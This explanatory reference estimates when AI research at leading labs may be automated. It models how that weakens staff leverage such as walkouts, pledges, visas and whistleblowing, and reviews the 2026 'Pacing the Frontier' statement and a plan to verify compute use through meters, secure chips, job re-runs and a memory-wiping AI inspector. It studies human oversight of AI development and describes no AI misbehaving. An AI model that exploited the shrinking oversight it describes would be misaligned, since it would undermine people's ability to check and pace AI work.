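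The result depends heavily on the inputs. Starting from Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for u, 1.04, would require nearly nine doublings and delay the milestone until 2030. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the milestone forward to November 2027.

The full model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research as it takes over coding tasks, and later the choice of experiments, so the next improvement arrives sooner. The model also includes computing power, the number of human researchers, and the time a lab needs to train a new AI system before the lab can benefit from its discoveries.

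Earlier versions used METR's time horizons to predict when the automated coder would arrive. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised this because the date could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. By August the AI Futures Project was also using the revenue of the leading AI company and, as its preferred method, the speed-up of engineers. All three methods gave nearly the same date with Kokotajlo's estimates. This is mildly reassuring, but weaker evidence than agreement between three independent studies, because one person supplied the estimates for all three.

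In August, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. All three assumed that nobody would deliberately slow the work down.

Three months later, the group's forecasts were much closer together. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's finding about Anthropic to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the set, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

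Three of their four methods gave a date in 2027. Extending the recent rate of progress in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the levels in Anthropic's automation index gave late 2027, and extending staff's own estimates of their speed-up gave mid-2028. Their August model, limited to the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, gave February 2027.

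That last date deserves the least weight. The model behind it gave the observed speed-up less than a 4% chance, so something is wrong with the model, and keeping only its most extreme runs does not fix the problem. A search for the cause was inconclusive. The other forecasts are not independent of one another, since nearly all of them use METR's assessment or Anthropic's own figures. An error in those sources would shift most of the forecasts in the same direction.

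Other forecasters changed their estimates less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if labs made no effort to slow down and still had nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

### Extending Anthropic's index

A simpler extrapolation uses Anthropic's index, in which the share of research work that Claude led rose from about 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If the share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% around February 2028. Chan, Winter and colleagues date the 1% to March instead, which gives a faster rise and a date of November 2027.

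All three curves in the table pass through both of Anthropic's figures, so we can't tell from those figures alone whether the path is a straight line. New technologies often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain. Or Claude might take over the easiest tasks first, and then about a quarter of the remaining tasks every six months.

| Shape of the curve | Claude leads 50% | Claude leads 90% | Claude leads 99% |
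|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | October 2026 | Early 2027 | Mid-2027 |
| Straight line | February 2027 | November 2027 | Early 2028 |
| A quarter of the remaining tasks every six months | April 2027 | January 2030 | Around the start of 2034 |

The curves give similar dates for when Claude will lead half of the work but vastly different dates for when it will lead nearly all of it. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the same data, which Mowshowitz quotes, falls between the S-curve and the straight line. Todd projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and will plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

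Even if Claude led 100% of tasks, a lab would still need people to supervise them. If supervising took a tenth of the time that doing the work used to take, a lab with 1,000 researchers would still need 100 of them for the same amount of research. It would need more if it used its agents to do more research, as it surely would. Forecasters could estimate when a lab would no longer need supervisors from the share of work Claude does autonomously, but that share was zero in August, so there is no trend to extend.

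### Limits on computing power

Even a lab with unlimited agents could run short of chips for its experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. The counterargument is that researchers can already predict some results in large models from very small ones, and that AI may get better at making these predictions. Nobody has published the data that would settle the question.

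Computing power may also explain part of the acceleration that made forecasters revise their dates. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the main cause, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's formula gives a speed-up of 1.24 with no extra contribution from AI. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips.

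Tadepalli also tests whether the implied gain in labour is believable. In Greenblatt's formula, an overall speed-up of about 1.6 requires researchers who work seven times as fast. A lab with such researchers would rather lose 98% of them, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best models. OpenAI's median respondent would have given up only 40% of the team, or 30% of the computing power, to keep the best models. Tadepalli calculates that those answers imply researchers about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 10–12% faster.

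OpenAI is a different company from Anthropic, and its question left out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, so the true figure is probably higher than 1.3. Tadepalli agrees, but doubts that it is much higher. If Tadepalli is right, the AI Futures Project has overestimated how close Anthropic is to an automated researcher.

A shortage of chips would mainly protect the researchers who can tell which experiments are worth running.

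### Limits on working in parallel

Some obstacles would matter mostly after agents can do the research. An intelligence explosion depends on how much faster research goes when a lab adds labour (which economists write as λ) and how quickly new ideas become harder to find (β). If agents do all the research, and better software means proportionally more agents, progress accelerates only when r = λ/β is greater than 1.

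Chan, Winter and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, though the plausible range for two of them extends below 1. Averaging the fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

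Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that in such models a lab can make good use of any number of researchers at once. To get better robots, a factory has to find an improvement, build it and test it, and no number of engineers can double its productivity in ten minutes. In Trammell's model, research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the effort available or the technology for dividing up the work and combining the results. If that technology improves as fast as the supply of agents grows, the explosion goes ahead as usual. If it improves more slowly, the explosion comes later, or progress settles at a faster but steady rate.

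Agents should be easier to coordinate than people, as Trammell accepts. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share every experiment log. This could bring a large one-time gain, but the number of agents that can work usefully together would still be finite. Trammell also notes that AI models presumably won't leave a lab to found a competitor. If so, automation would remove one of the main ways researchers can now threaten their employers.

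Training runs also take time, currently three months or more for the largest. Labs can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving a model after its main training, but Chan, Winter and colleagues do not know how far that can go.

### Research taste and the hardest tasks

Researchers stress research taste most as an obstacle to automation, but some recent evidence suggests it may be a weaker obstacle than they thought. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead mention preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, and Chan, Winter and colleagues cite work in which AI sometimes predicted better than experts which ideas would succeed. But P-Zero used tasks with verifiable answers, and the predictions could also be checked against whether the ideas succeeded. Judgments that nobody can check quickly are a harder case, as METR found with its evaluation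 designs.

More generally, the tasks that AI does worst could hold back everything else. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, models can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as they can on METR's test set when the work is easy and cheap to check. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, they can handle only a half to a third of the METR length. The easily checked tasks they can handle are therefore 40 to 60 times as long as the ordinary internal ones.

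Even a gap this large may not last at the rate time horizons have been growing. If they double every three months, a 40- to 60-fold gap closes in 16 to 18 months. This assumes that models improve as fast on ordinary internal work as on METR's tests. Redwood Research saw no sign that the smaller of its two gaps was growing rapidly. But models may improve much more slowly than average on a few kinds of work, and Chan, Winter and colleagues found no data on which ones.

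### Lab researchers and academics

Researchers' views on how serious these obstacles are depend partly on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. The academics were more divided, and several thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Former lab staff had mixed views.

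The interviewees gave several explanations for the split, none of which establishes which group is right. Lab researchers had seen firsthand how earlier objections failed, and their employers encouraged them to discuss recursive self-improvement. Academics remembered their field's decades of broken promises and risked looking like cranks if they raised the subject. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a lab, and labs gain from impressing investors.

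Optimists and sceptics shared some views. Fifteen interviewees, drawn from both groups, distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Twenty interviewees counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. One professor in China expected that once AI could run complete research cycles, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means."

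The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than most. The team found seven through a search for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and others through its contacts. One person sorted the answers into themes, and no one else checked the sorting.

Some of the predictions are old enough to test. In 2024 Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers about which parts of their work AI would take over. They mostly expected coding and debugging to go first, and that has happened. In another study from that period, five researchers imagined that AI had fully automated their field and discussed what would still slow it down. No lab is close enough to full automation to test their answers. One of Field and colleagues' more sceptical interviewees, a doctoral student, doubted that language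 models could produce ideas that change the whole field, but expected AI to find much more efficient ways of pre-training within a year or two. About 14 months later, OpenAI credited Codex with helping to generate key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI did not say how large the gains were, so this only partly confirms the prediction.

### How forecasters have done so far

Survey forecasts of automation depend heavily on how the question is worded. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but it didn't reach a 50% chance that every human occupation would be fully automatable until 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same event, and neither is about AI research in particular, so the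 answers are weak evidence of when labs could do without researchers.

Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

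*AI 2027* erred in the other direction at first, forecasting faster progress than occurred on most measures. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the forecast pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. But on the measure that matters most for automating research, the AI-driven speed-up, the scenario was too slow. According to Lifland and colleagues, the speed-up that METR's assessment implies for Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario.

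As a rough correction, Todd suggests assuming that whatever company leaders promise in six months will take six to 18 months. OpenAI repeated its target of March 2028 for an automated researcher 18 months before that date. Stretching those 18 months by the same proportion gives a range from March 2028 to March 2031, although a rule drawn from short-term promises may not hold for longer ones.

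## How quickly each lever would lose force

When each lever stops working depends on how people and agents share the work, so even an accurate date for the automation of AI research would not be enough to determine the timing. A walkout may stop hurting a lab that still employs hundreds of researchers, and a change to student visa rules may come too late to matter years before walkouts lose their force. A small model makes the main possibilities easier to compare.

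### While every project needs people

Suppose agents do a share a of the hours that research used to take from people, and a share w of the staff walks out. Suppose also that a lab's tasks are strict complements. Each project then needs all of them in fixed proportions, and extra code is worthless until somebody chooses the experiment to run with it. Finally, the lab's computing power allows a pace of at most C. If the pace before automation counts as 1, the pace after the walkout is

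pace = min((1 − w)/(1 − a), C)

where "min" picks the smaller of the two numbers. The fraction comes from counting hours. A project that once took 100 hours of human work now takes 100 × (1 − a), and the people who stay can supply a share 1 − w of the hours the lab used to have. The model assumes that nobody ever has to wait for an agent.

As long as labour limits a lab's pace, a walkout by a share w of its staff slows the lab by the same share, however much of the work agents do. Before automation, losing 40% of its staff would cut a lab's pace from 1 to 0.6. If the lab has plenty of chips and agents do half the hours, it works at twice its old pace with all its staff, and the same walkout cuts its pace from 2 to 1.2 (0.6/0.5). If agents do 90% of the hours, the pace falls from 10 to 6. The loss is 40% in each case because, as agents take over more tasks, each person who leaves holds up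 more machine work.

A lab running at 1.2 is still faster than it was before it had agents, and the formula gives a pace of at least 1 whenever w is no larger than a. This kind of automation therefore doesn't reduce the leverage of staff who want a concession, but it makes a campaign to slow AI research to its old speed much harder. If agents do 75% of the hours, more than three-quarters of the researchers at every leading lab would have to stop work.

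Anthropic's automation index comes closest to measuring a because, as The Rundown AI notes, it weights tasks by human working time. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026. If supervising a task takes a tenth of the time that doing it used to take, agents had taken over about 23% of the hours through those tasks alone (an a of about 0.23), which would raise the pace of research to 1.3 times its old level. METR's assessment implies that AI by itself had raised Anthropic's pace to roughly 1.7 times its old level by October, which would need an a of about 0.41. The gap between the two estimates could come from tasks on which Claude only helps, from two more months of progress, or from errors in either figure. These estimates imply that somewhere between 23% and 41% of Anthropic's research staff could have left that autumn before the company fell back to its old pace.

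OpenAI expects research tasks to be something like strict complements. It wrote in its September report that the least automatable tasks will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. But the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code suggests that strict complementarity is too strong an assumption.

### When computing power sets the pace

Once computing power limits the pace of research, a lab can lose some of its staff without slowing down. If agents do a share a of the hours and the chips allow C times the old pace, the share of staff who can leave is 1 − C(1 − a). For example, if agents do 75% of the hours and the chips allow twice the old pace, the full staff could support four times the old pace, but the lab can run only enough experiments for half that. Half the staff (1 − 2 × 0.25) could therefore leave.

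The table shows what happens as agents take over more of the work at a lab whose chips allow twice the old pace.

| Share of hours agents do | Pace with full staff | Pace after 40% leave | Loss | Share who could leave at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.6 | 40% | None |
| 25% | 1.33 | 0.8 | 40% | None |
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 | 40% | None |
| 60% | 2 | 1.5 | 25% | 20% |
| 70% | 2 | 2 | None | 40% |
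| 75% | 2 | 2 | None | 50% |
| 90% | 2 | 2 | None | 80% |

A walkout keeps its full force until agents do half the work, and has none left by the time they do 70%. If their share grew as fast as Claude's share of Anthropic's research did between February and August 2026, going from 50% to 70% would take about five months. Staff might not notice that they were losing leverage, since they would still be busy and the lab would be moving faster than ever. The clearest sign would be experiments waiting for chips rather than for someone to design them.

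The loss of force is temporary, because labs keep buying chips. If the lab with agents doing 75% of the hours raised its ceiling from 2 to 4, it would need all its staff again, and a walkout by 40% of them would again cut its output by 40%. Under strict complements, a chip shortage weakens researchers' leverage, so a government that restricts a lab's chips also makes it easier for the lab to ignore its staff.

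OpenAI's September report includes a small test of what happens to chips when one line of research stops. On 7 August, after early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company required staff to run the model in more secure environments. Over the next week, the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures cover only reinforcement learning, and nobody had walked out, so plenty of people were available to use the freed chips. They still suggest that a team that refuses to work on one model can delay that model without slowing the lab much, as long as colleagues on other projects have experiments ready to run.

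A hard ceiling is also a simplification. In Greenblatt's formula, which raises labour to the power 0.55, more labour always helps a little. A 40% walkout then slows the lab by about 25% at any level of automation (1 − 0.6^0.55). A walkout therefore never has the force that strict complements would give it, but its effect doesn't suddenly collapse as automation increases.

Outsiders could judge which of these descriptions fits a lab if it published a few figures. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track, among other things, how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, how they divide their computing power, and what share of research spending goes to capital such as chips rather than wages. Records of researchers' time would give a fairly direct estimate of a. Because some of this information is commercially sensitive, they suggest that governments collect it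 confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

### If agents can do anyone's work

Agents may instead become substitutes, able to do whatever a researcher does but less well. Let the lab run n agent-workdays for every human workday, and let each be worth q days of human work. A lab with 1,000 researchers then has as much labour as 1,000 × (1 + nq) people without agents. If a share w of the staff leaves and all the agents keep running, the lab loses only the people, so

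loss = w/(1 + nq)

At OpenAI, n was 5.7 in October 2026. Nobody has measured q. If q is 0.1, so that ten agent-workdays are worth one day of a researcher's work, the loss is 0.64w, and a 40% walkout reduces the lab's research by about 25%. The same walkout reduces it by about 10% if q is 0.5, and by 6% if q is 1, meaning an agent's day is as good as a person's.

The product nq has been rising, though how fast is uncertain. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that researchers' use of agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about once a month. Running time has grown more slowly, from 3.1 agent-workdays in mid-August to 5.7 in October, which implies a doubling time of a little over two months. If that continued and q stayed at 0.1, n would reach 10 around the end of 2026, and a walkout would hurt OpenAI half as much as it would have without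 agents. But q probably falls as n rises, because people give agents the most useful jobs first, so the tenth agent may be doing less useful work, such as tidying up documentation.

The formula also depends on the remaining staff keeping every agent usefully occupied. After a 40% walkout, each person would have to supervise 9.5 agent-workdays (76 hours of running time) a day instead of 5.7. OpenAI's researchers still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so this would be hard in 2026. If each person can supervise at most 5.7, the agents' work falls in proportion to the staff and the loss rises back to w.

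### Two readings of the headcount survey

The median answer in OpenAI's survey was to give up 40% of the team to have agents, which fits both versions of the model. With strict complements and enough chips, six people with agents match ten without them when 0.6/(1 − a) = 1, so a is 0.4. With substitutes and 5.7 agent-workdays for each of the six people, they match when 0.6 × (1 + 5.7q) = 1, so q is about 0.12, close to the illustrative 0.1 used above.

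The two readings imply different effects if 40% of the staff walk out. If people and agents are complements, the walkout cancels the whole speed-up from agents. If they are substitutes and the agents keep running, the lab loses 24% of its pace but is still about 27% faster than it was without agents. We cannot tell from the survey which reading is right.

Both readings probably put the agents' contribution too low, because the survey compared the agents with GPT-5.2 rather than with working without AI. Raising a increases the share of staff who can leave before the lab falls to its old pace, and raising q reduces the harm a walkout does to the lab, so either correction weakens the lever.

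### Who leaves matters as well as how many

Neither version of the model distinguishes one researcher from another. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, takes differences in skill into account in a thought experiment. It compares an ordinary AI company that has 4,000 research staff and a year to work with a slower one that has the same total computing power but only 800 staff, a week, and nobody better than the ordinary company's median researcher. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the ordinary company would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what the slower one achieved. They then argue that a company with 200,000 automated researchers, each as good as the best humans and working 50 times as fast, should outpace the ordinary company by at least as much as the ordinary company outpaces the slower one.

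A walkout reverses this thought experiment by making the company smaller. To allow for the difficulty of dividing work among many people, Greenblatt and Lifland assume that output grows with headcount to the power 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 staff, and to the power 0.3 above that. At an exponent of 0.7, losing 40% of a lab's staff reduces its output by about 30%, and losing 80% reduces it by about two-thirds. At 0.3, losing 40% reduces output by only 14%. These exponents are assumptions, chosen partly to avoid overstating what a huge automated workforce could do, but they imply that each departure matters less as a lab's combined workforce of people and agents grows.

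Differences in talent work the other way. Greenblatt and Lifland write that the best researchers matter more than the median one, which is why they took the best away from the slow company. A walkout that includes the few people who choose a lab's best experiments could therefore set the lab back far more than the formula predicts, while one made up mostly of people whose work agents already do could have almost no effect. Employees planning a protest rarely get to choose who joins, because those who object most strongly take part, whatever their jobs.

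### The last indispensable people

If agents do most of the work, the people who remain necessary might be more powerful than researchers have ever been. The model supports this up to a point. If agents do 95% of the hours and the chips allow twice the old pace, the lab needs only 100 of its original 1,000 researchers. If it employs only those 100, each accounts for 1% of research at the doubled pace, which is 20 times as much as each of the original 1,000 did. They would also find it easier to act together, since a pledge covering the essential staff of five such labs would need about 500 signatures instead of thousands.

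The forum post *AI safety has 12 months left*, written soon after the employee letters of early 2026, argues that threatening to leave gives employees bargaining power only if their departure would create a problem the lab can't solve in some other way. It expects safety researchers to stay scarce for only 12 to 18 months, until some time between spring and autumn 2027. One reader replied that safety researchers may never have had much leverage of their own. If labs pay for safety work mainly to keep their star capabilities researchers happy, the balance would shift only when agents can replace the stars. Until then, the stars would protect their more replaceable colleagues for as long as they cared about those colleagues' work. Another reader flatly denied that safety researchers lack leverage.

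However, a lab that needs only 100 people, or 20, can choose ones who won't object, which it can't do if it needs all 1,000. Suppose 200 of the original 1,000 would be willing to walk out over a dangerous project. If the lab picked 20 people at random, about four would be objectors, and there would be about a 1% chance of getting none. But if managers know who the objectors are, they can fill all 20 places from the other 800. This can also happen without deliberate selection, since people who dislike a project tend to ask for other work.

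A lab that needs only 20 people to supervise its agents can also pay them $50 million a year each. That would cost $1 billion, which is within the range that one large training run can cost, while paying 1,000 people at that rate would cost $50 billion. The lab can also train replacements. It can afford to employ 40 people, so that any half of them could leave without slowing it. In 2025 no lab could have kept a backup for each of its best researchers, because not enough such people existed.

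A lab that shrinks loses the slack that protects it from resignations. A lab that needs 100 people and still employs 1,000 can withstand a walkout by 900 of them, but once it has laid off those 900, each resignation takes away someone it needs. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* gives business reasons to expect the layoffs anyway. Skilled employees cost much more than AI, and in areas where AI is already better, as in chess, a human partner may only slow it down. The essay also says a company might keep people out of loyalty, caution, or concern about losing human oversight. Staff at such a company would have less bargaining power than staff at one that had made the layoffs, but more of them would see what was going on.

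The lab's options have weaknesses too. Managers can misjudge who will object, particularly to a project that nobody has thought of yet. Understudies are useful only if they understand the systems well, and labs that hire fewer junior staff will have fewer people to train. A sudden mass resignation would do the most damage in the months when agents do nearly everything but still need expert supervision that no newcomer can provide.

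The last indispensable people will probably gain power, but for a limited time, and more as individuals than as a group with a common cause. Google's 2026 dispute over its Pentagon contract came close to testing this, when a petition rested on the hope that one irreplaceable scientist would threaten to leave. The lab has a large say in who these people are, and so in whether they use their power. How long they keep it depends on how soon agents can supervise other agents.

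### Why slow levers expire first

A lever that takes years to work loses its value years before automation arrives. Suppose a government adopts a measure in year t, the measure takes T years to add its first useful researcher, and labs stop needing additional human researchers in year D. That researcher provides D − t − T years of useful work. If the result is negative, the measure comes too late.

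An O-1 visa takes one to three months to bring in an experienced researcher. One granted in December 2026 would add about seven years of work if labs stop needing more people at the start of 2034, or about one year if they stop at the start of 2028. A more generous visa for doctoral students would take about eight and a half years to have an effect, counting the doctorate and three years at a lab. If adopted in December 2026, it would produce its first experienced researcher in the middle of 2035, after both of those dates.

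The student visa would lose force early even if automation took much longer than that. If labs needed new researchers until 2040, a visa policy adopted at the end of 2026 would give about four and a half years of work per student. One adopted at the end of 2029 would give about a year and a half, and one adopted from the middle of 2031 onward would give nothing. Even if labs in 2031 still employed many people, and researchers were as scarce and well paid as ever, a visa policy adopted then would have no effect on those labs.

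Including three years at a lab in the delay may be too strict, since labs hire new computer science PhDs and get some use from them immediately. Without those years, the delay is about five and a half years. If labs stop needing people at the start of 2034, a student visa policy would then be worth adopting until about the middle of 2028. But agents are taking over the work of new hires first, so counting only the years after researchers gain that experience may be more accurate.

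### Estimated dates for each lever

The dates in the table below are this reference's own estimates, not published forecasts. They describe when a lever would lose half its force at a lab like Anthropic, and they depend on these assumptions:

- Automation follows one of the three curves that fit Anthropic's index. Claude leads 99% of the research by mid-2027 on the fast path (the S-curve), by early 2028 on the middle path (the straight line) and around the start of 2034 on the slow path (a quarter of the remaining tasks every six months).
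- Supervising a task takes a tenth of the time that doing it used to take, so a is nine-tenths of the share Claude leads.
- People and agents are strict complements, and computing power allows two to three times the old pace. The ranges come from using 2 for the earlier date and 3 for the later one.
- A walkout has lost half its force when the departure of 40% of the staff costs the lab 20% of its pace instead of 40%. That happens when Claude leads 69% of the work if the ceiling is 2, and 83% if it is 3.
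- Foreign nationals make up 40% of the research staff, so barring them has the same effect as a 40% walkout.
- A pledge has lost half its force when a lab needs half as many specialists as before.
- Whistleblowing has lost half its force when 28 of every 100 potential witnesses remain. If each has a 2% chance of speaking up, the chance that somebody does has by then fallen from 87% to 43%. Labs are assumed to take a year to cut staff they no longer need, and these dates use a ceiling of 2.

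| Lever | What it rests on | Delay | What breaks it | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkouts and threats to resign | Staff whom the lab can't quickly replace | Days | The remaining staff and agents can use all the chips | End of 2026 | Mid to late 2027 | Early 2028 to early 2029 |
| Visa limits on experienced researchers | Labs that need foreign staff | 1 to 7 months | The lab can fill its few posts with citizens and permanent residents | End of 2026 | Mid to late 2027 | Early 2028 to early 2029 |
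| Pledges and career norms | Nearly every specialist, at every lab, refusing | Months to years | Labs need fewer people than the number who won't sign | Early 2027 | Late 2027 | 2029 to 2030 |
| Whistleblowing and public protest | People who see the work, understand it and will talk | Days to months | Few people see the work, or those who do can't follow it | 2028 or later | 2029 or later | 2032 or later |
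| Student visas | Labs needing many new people a decade from now | 8 to 13 years | Automation arrives before the students do | Too late since about 2019 | Too late since about 2019 | Too late since about 2025 |
| Bans on working for foreign labs | Foreign labs that depend on people under the government's authority | Days | Foreign labs train and keep their own staff | Already weak against Chinese AI labs | Already weak | Already weak |

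The dates for walkouts are the least certain. In the fast column, a walkout at Anthropic would already have lost half its force, and no figure published since August can confirm or rule that out. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating over the next year, which suggests that chips were not yet the limit in October. A higher ceiling would move every date in that row later. If limits on computing power are as soft as Greenblatt's formula implies, the force of a walkout may never fall sharply. The substitutes formula tends to give dates that are too early. With q at 0.1 and running time growing as it did in the autumn, it also gives about the end of 2026 for OpenAI.

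The middle column seems the best single guess for Anthropic, though it gives little weight to the chance that the hardest fifth of the work will take years to automate, which would push the dates towards the slow column. For Google DeepMind, which reported no significant speed-up in October, all the dates would be later, and its staff may keep their bargaining power well after Anthropic's have lost theirs. This difference weakens any attempt to slow the whole field by withholding labour, because the lab least affected by a walkout is likely to be the one furthest ahead.

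Pledges have so little force to begin with that halving it matters less than the table might suggest. In the example of the 200 pre-training specialists, more than 95% had to sign to keep every lab from filling its team. If agents cut each lab's need from ten specialists to five, more than 97.5% must sign, and the same 20 people who refuse can staff four labs instead of two. Agents will probably take over this kind of work later than most, so the true dates may be a year or more after the ones shown. Even so, no pledge so far has come near either percentage.

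Whistleblowing and public protest outlast the other levers because one informed person can be enough. How long they last depends less on how capable agents are than on whether labs dismiss people they no longer need, and Anthropic was still adding research staff in 2026. But the estimate is based on the number of witnesses and doesn't account for how much they understand. If staff stop following the agents' work, as some at OpenAI and Anthropic say is already happening, this lever could lose half its force much sooner than the table shows, even without layoffs.

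## The July 2026 employee statement and levers that do not rest on talent

On 28 July 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier*, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to find ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", through both technology and rules. Pacing means being able to slow AI research on purpose at all the leading companies together. The signers asked for these new levers instead of using their own leverage as talent, and they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

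They reasoned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could advance capabilities faster than people can understand or control them, and that society might then need to buy time. But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to coordinate a slowdown.

A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the first evening has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives 1,224 a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison gives 1,324 by the start of August. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon.

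### Influence without a threat

None of the signers promised to resign or stop work if the government refused. They had no employer to pressure, since some of their own executives had signed. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In the earlier petitions, staff asked one employer to give up a contract. This time, staff and employers together asked the government for a way to pace AI, and their influence came from their expertise and from earning their living by making AI progress faster.

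Automation will weaken researchers' bargaining power, but it would not weaken the tools the signers asked for. On the middle path estimated above, walkouts at Anthropic lose half their force in mid to late 2027, a little over a year after the statement. A reliable way to check what a rival's data centre is doing would be as useful in 2030 as in 2027, even if the labs no longer employed the people who asked for it.

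Because the statement makes no threat, a government loses nothing immediately by ignoring signatories who will carry on working anyway. Executives could also endorse it easily, since it commits no company to anything until somebody builds the tools. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed but added that labs should start designing such mechanisms themselves, before the government gets involved.

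### Objections, and what Washington did

Stan reports three objections to the statement: that China would not slow down, that the companies were acting in bad faith, and that rules would protect the leading companies. The last objection is stronger against expensive licences, which small firms struggle to afford, than against a cap on model capabilities, because a cap would hold back the leaders first and let others catch up.

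In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the think tank the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) want the government to prepare, but they point out that the statement's signers gave no specific evidence that full automation is close, that it would be dangerous, or that pacing is the right answer. They found some empirical support for the first claim and could not rule out the other two, which rest more on qualitative arguments. They also object that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies.

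Washington's response has been mixed, as the September safety accord and the two stalled Senate bills showed. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The government can act quickly, as it did with its June export-control order against Anthropic, but that order did not limit the pace of research.

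### The Institute for Progress's plan

Fist and colleagues published 23 recommendations on 6 August, nine days after the statement. They want the government to decide in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous, and at what point, but they do not want to slow AI research now. If a lab crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as making models safer or spreading existing AI through the economy. One example of a threshold is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

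To make such judgments, the government needs its own experts. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside the labs. The institute had earlier proposed 184 staff for that budget, or about $457,000 a person including all other costs. Meta reportedly offered Matt Deitke alone a package worth about $62.5 million a year. CAISI would have to compete for scarce experts with employers who can pay far more, at least until automation leaves more researchers looking for work.

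Several of the recommendations concern verification, meaning ways for companies or countries to check that others are keeping an agreement. A domestic law could rely on the threat of legal action, but an American company can't sue a Chinese lab into compliance. Fist and colleagues describe four methods:

- Meters attached to a data centre could record its power use. Training a model usually draws more power, in large coordinated peaks, than running a finished one.
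- Secure hardware inside the chips could report what they are running without revealing trade secrets.
- Inspectors could re-run a small random sample of a data centre's jobs and see whether the results match.
- A trusted AI system could inspect confidential records, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory.

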